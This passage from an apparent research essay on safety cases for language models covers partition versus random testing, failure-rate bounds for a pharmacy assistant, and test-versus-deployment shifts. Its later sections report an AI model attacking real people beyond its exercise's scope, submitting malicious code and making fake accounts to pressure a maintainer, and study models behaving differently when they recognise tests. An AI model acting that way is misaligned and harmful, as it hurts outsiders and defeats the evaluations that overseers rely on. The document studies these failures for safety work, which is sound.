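| Spread evenly | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| All in the large class | 9.6% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| All in the small class | 9.6% | 10% | 41% |

Giving each class the same number of tests greatly raises the chance of finding a failure if the failures are in the small class, but nearly halves it if they are in the large class. Giving each class tests in proportion to its size is safer. According to *PSALM* (2025), earlier studies proved that this is at least as good as random testing however the inputs are divided. Even a completely wrong mechanism map would therefore make the search for failures no worse than random testing, but the guaranteed improvement can be close to zero.

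Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied when partition testing, which chooses tests from each class of inputs, is better or worse than random testing. If all classes have the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is never worse. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, generalised these results and described when partition testing, even at its worst, is as good as random testing.

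Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, used theoretical models to compare partition testing with random testing. They found that partitioning usually adds little and is most valuable when testers base narrow classes on the failures they expect. *STADS* (2018) reports that an earlier experiment by Duran and Ntafos also found only a slight advantage for testing every class at least once. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, dispute some of the negative conclusions in this literature and demonstrate cases where partition testing is useful.

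A mechanism map would help most if failures were concentrated in particular mechanisms and the tester ran extra tests on inputs that use those mechanisms. It isn't known how often failures are concentrated this way in large language models. Enouen and Galhotra's small models made different errors when they relied on different mechanisms, which is some reason to expect it.

A safety case also has to bound how common failures could be when the tests find none. The calculation for rare input classes applies here too. After *n* random tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − α^(1/*n*), or about ln(1/α) / *n*, where α is the accepted chance of error. If the pharmacy assistant answers 3,300 random questions without a failure and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.09%.

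Suppose the developer instead chose the tests by class, with 3,000 random questions about orders, 300 about prescriptions and none about overdoses, and again saw no failures. For the bounds on the two tested classes to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have a 2.5% chance of error, so the calculation uses ln 40 ≈ 3.69. The bound for overdoses is 100%, because no test rules out that the assistant always fails on those questions.

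| Class | Share of questions | Tests | Bound on failure rate in the class | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.90 | 3,000 | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| Prescriptions | 0.099 | 300 | 1.22% | 0.12% |
| Overdoses | 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0.10% |
| All questions | 1 | 3,300 | | 0.33% |

The bound by class is more than three times as high as the bound from random tests, partly because each class is bounded separately. A developer who needs only the total can bound the tested classes together. This lowers the bound to about 0.20%, which is still more than twice the 0.09% from random tests. The map therefore does not tighten the bound on the average, but it does show where the claim has no support.

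The random tests can also miss this gap, because they would include only about three questions on overdoses. An assistant that gave harmful answers to half of all overdose questions would have an overall failure rate of only 0.05%, and would pass all 3,300 random tests about one time in five.

These calculations require the tests in each class to be a random sample of that class. If they are, the bound is valid even when members of the class behave differently. The premise that they behave alike is needed when the tester writes a few convenient examples instead, or when the mix of questions inside a class changes. If all 300 prescription tests were about adults, the bound of 1.22% would not apply to questions about children unless the assistant handles both kinds of question alike.

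Edges also need separate treatment, because a tester chooses on points and off points deliberately. These tests can reveal faults but don't count towards a failure-rate bound. To get a bound, the tester can treat the zone around an edge as its own class, estimate its share of real questions and draw random tests from it. This also works for a gradual boundary, where the zone is the whole transition.

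### Deployment inputs fall in the tested classes

Customers may ask different questions from the ones the developer expected. Suppose a poison-control line adopts the pharmacy assistant, so that orders make up 80% of questions and prescriptions and overdoses 10% each. The bounds within the classes still hold if the questions inside each class haven't changed, so the developer only has to recalculate the total:

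0.80 × 0.12% + 0.10 × 1.22% + 0.10 × 100% ≈ 10.2%

The bound from 3,300 random tests no longer applies, because those tests were a random sample of the old mix. The developer can't adjust it without classes. The map shows that almost all of the 10.2% comes from one class, so the developer can test that class. If 300 random overdose questions produced no failure, the bound for the new mix would fall to about 0.38%, even after allowing for a third class in the joint confidence level. For the old mix, the same 300 tests would lower the bound only from 0.33% to 0.26%.

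A developer can monitor a shift of this kind by classifying a sample of real questions. A model that distinguishes tests from real use is much harder to deal with. An overdose question from a tester and one from a frightened parent may have the same wording and belong to the same class on the developer's map. If the model detects some other cue and processes them differently, a mechanism boundary separates testing from deployment. More tests of the same kind would all fall on the testing side, so they can't reveal what happens in deployment.

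A model's view of its situation can be badly wrong, as an incident in July 2026 showed. UK AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It had stated that the people it targeted were simulated.

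Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published UK AISI's investigation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026). They recreated the situation in a simulator and edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four such edits, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

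So a tester who only asked Mythos 5 about its intentions would have learned little about what it does during a long task. The researchers suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to difficult tasks, but they didn't have the training information they needed to check. The coverage argument should put questions about an action in a separate class from opportunities to take it.

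They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Because the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended), Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether these models' low rates show better alignment or just a better ability to recognise such tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

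Recognition can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation, as the model in the July incident wrongly did.

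Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognizes it is being tested, both inside the model and in its written reasoning. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

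As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A safety case needs that information. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts found no failures, and recognition had influenced 430 of them. If only the other 570 represent real use, the 95% bound on the failure rate rises from 0.30% to 0.53%. Even the 0.53% bound assumes that the judge detects all recognition that matters and that the 570 are otherwise a fair sample of deployment.

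It would be better to measure directly whether a model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test. If it doesn't, recognition doesn't matter for the safety case, and the 1,000 transcripts can be kept as one group. If it does, the developer has found a boundary to add to the map and has to collect evidence from the deployment side, for example by reviewing real conversations.

### The map survives an update

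In traditional engineering, the justification for a system largely holds until the design changes. Lee and colleagues note that owners of AI applications often can't freeze the system, because another company maintains the underlying model and may update it without notice. The model behind the pharmacy's assistant, for example, might change over a weekend.

A small update seems likely to leave most mechanisms in place, but a developer can't tell from the version number how small an update is. In the 100 simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1. The difference might come from a changed mechanism or from better recognition of tests. Either way, a failure rate measured on one version would have been a very poor estimate for the other.

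Google DeepMind similarly assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level for that capability. The external reviewers object that developers are working to increase some of these capabilities, because a model that is aware of its situation is also more useful. They want the safety case to specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

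A mechanism map could make such a condition precise. After an update, the developer could draw 300 random inputs from each class and check whether the new model still uses the expected mechanism on each one. If all 300 pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the mechanism has changed for less than about 1% of the class. The pharmacy assistant has three classes, so it would need 900 checks.

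Before running these checks, the developer would have to find the mechanism again in the new model and repeat the transfer test. A classifier that recognises the mechanism from the old model's internal state may not work on the new model, whose features can be stored elsewhere. The sample could also miss a new mechanism that the model uses on very few inputs, so passing all 900 checks would justify keeping the old map for common inputs but not for rare ones. Even an unchanged mechanism may give different answers in the new model, so the old failure-rate bounds also need new behavioural tests.

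Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover a system from the start of development until it is taken out of service. For a mechanism map, this would mean recording the model version, prompt and tools for which each boundary was found, and rechecking the map whenever one of them changes. A pharmacy that rents its model can do this only if the supplier announces updates and either gives access to the model's internal state or runs the checks itself.
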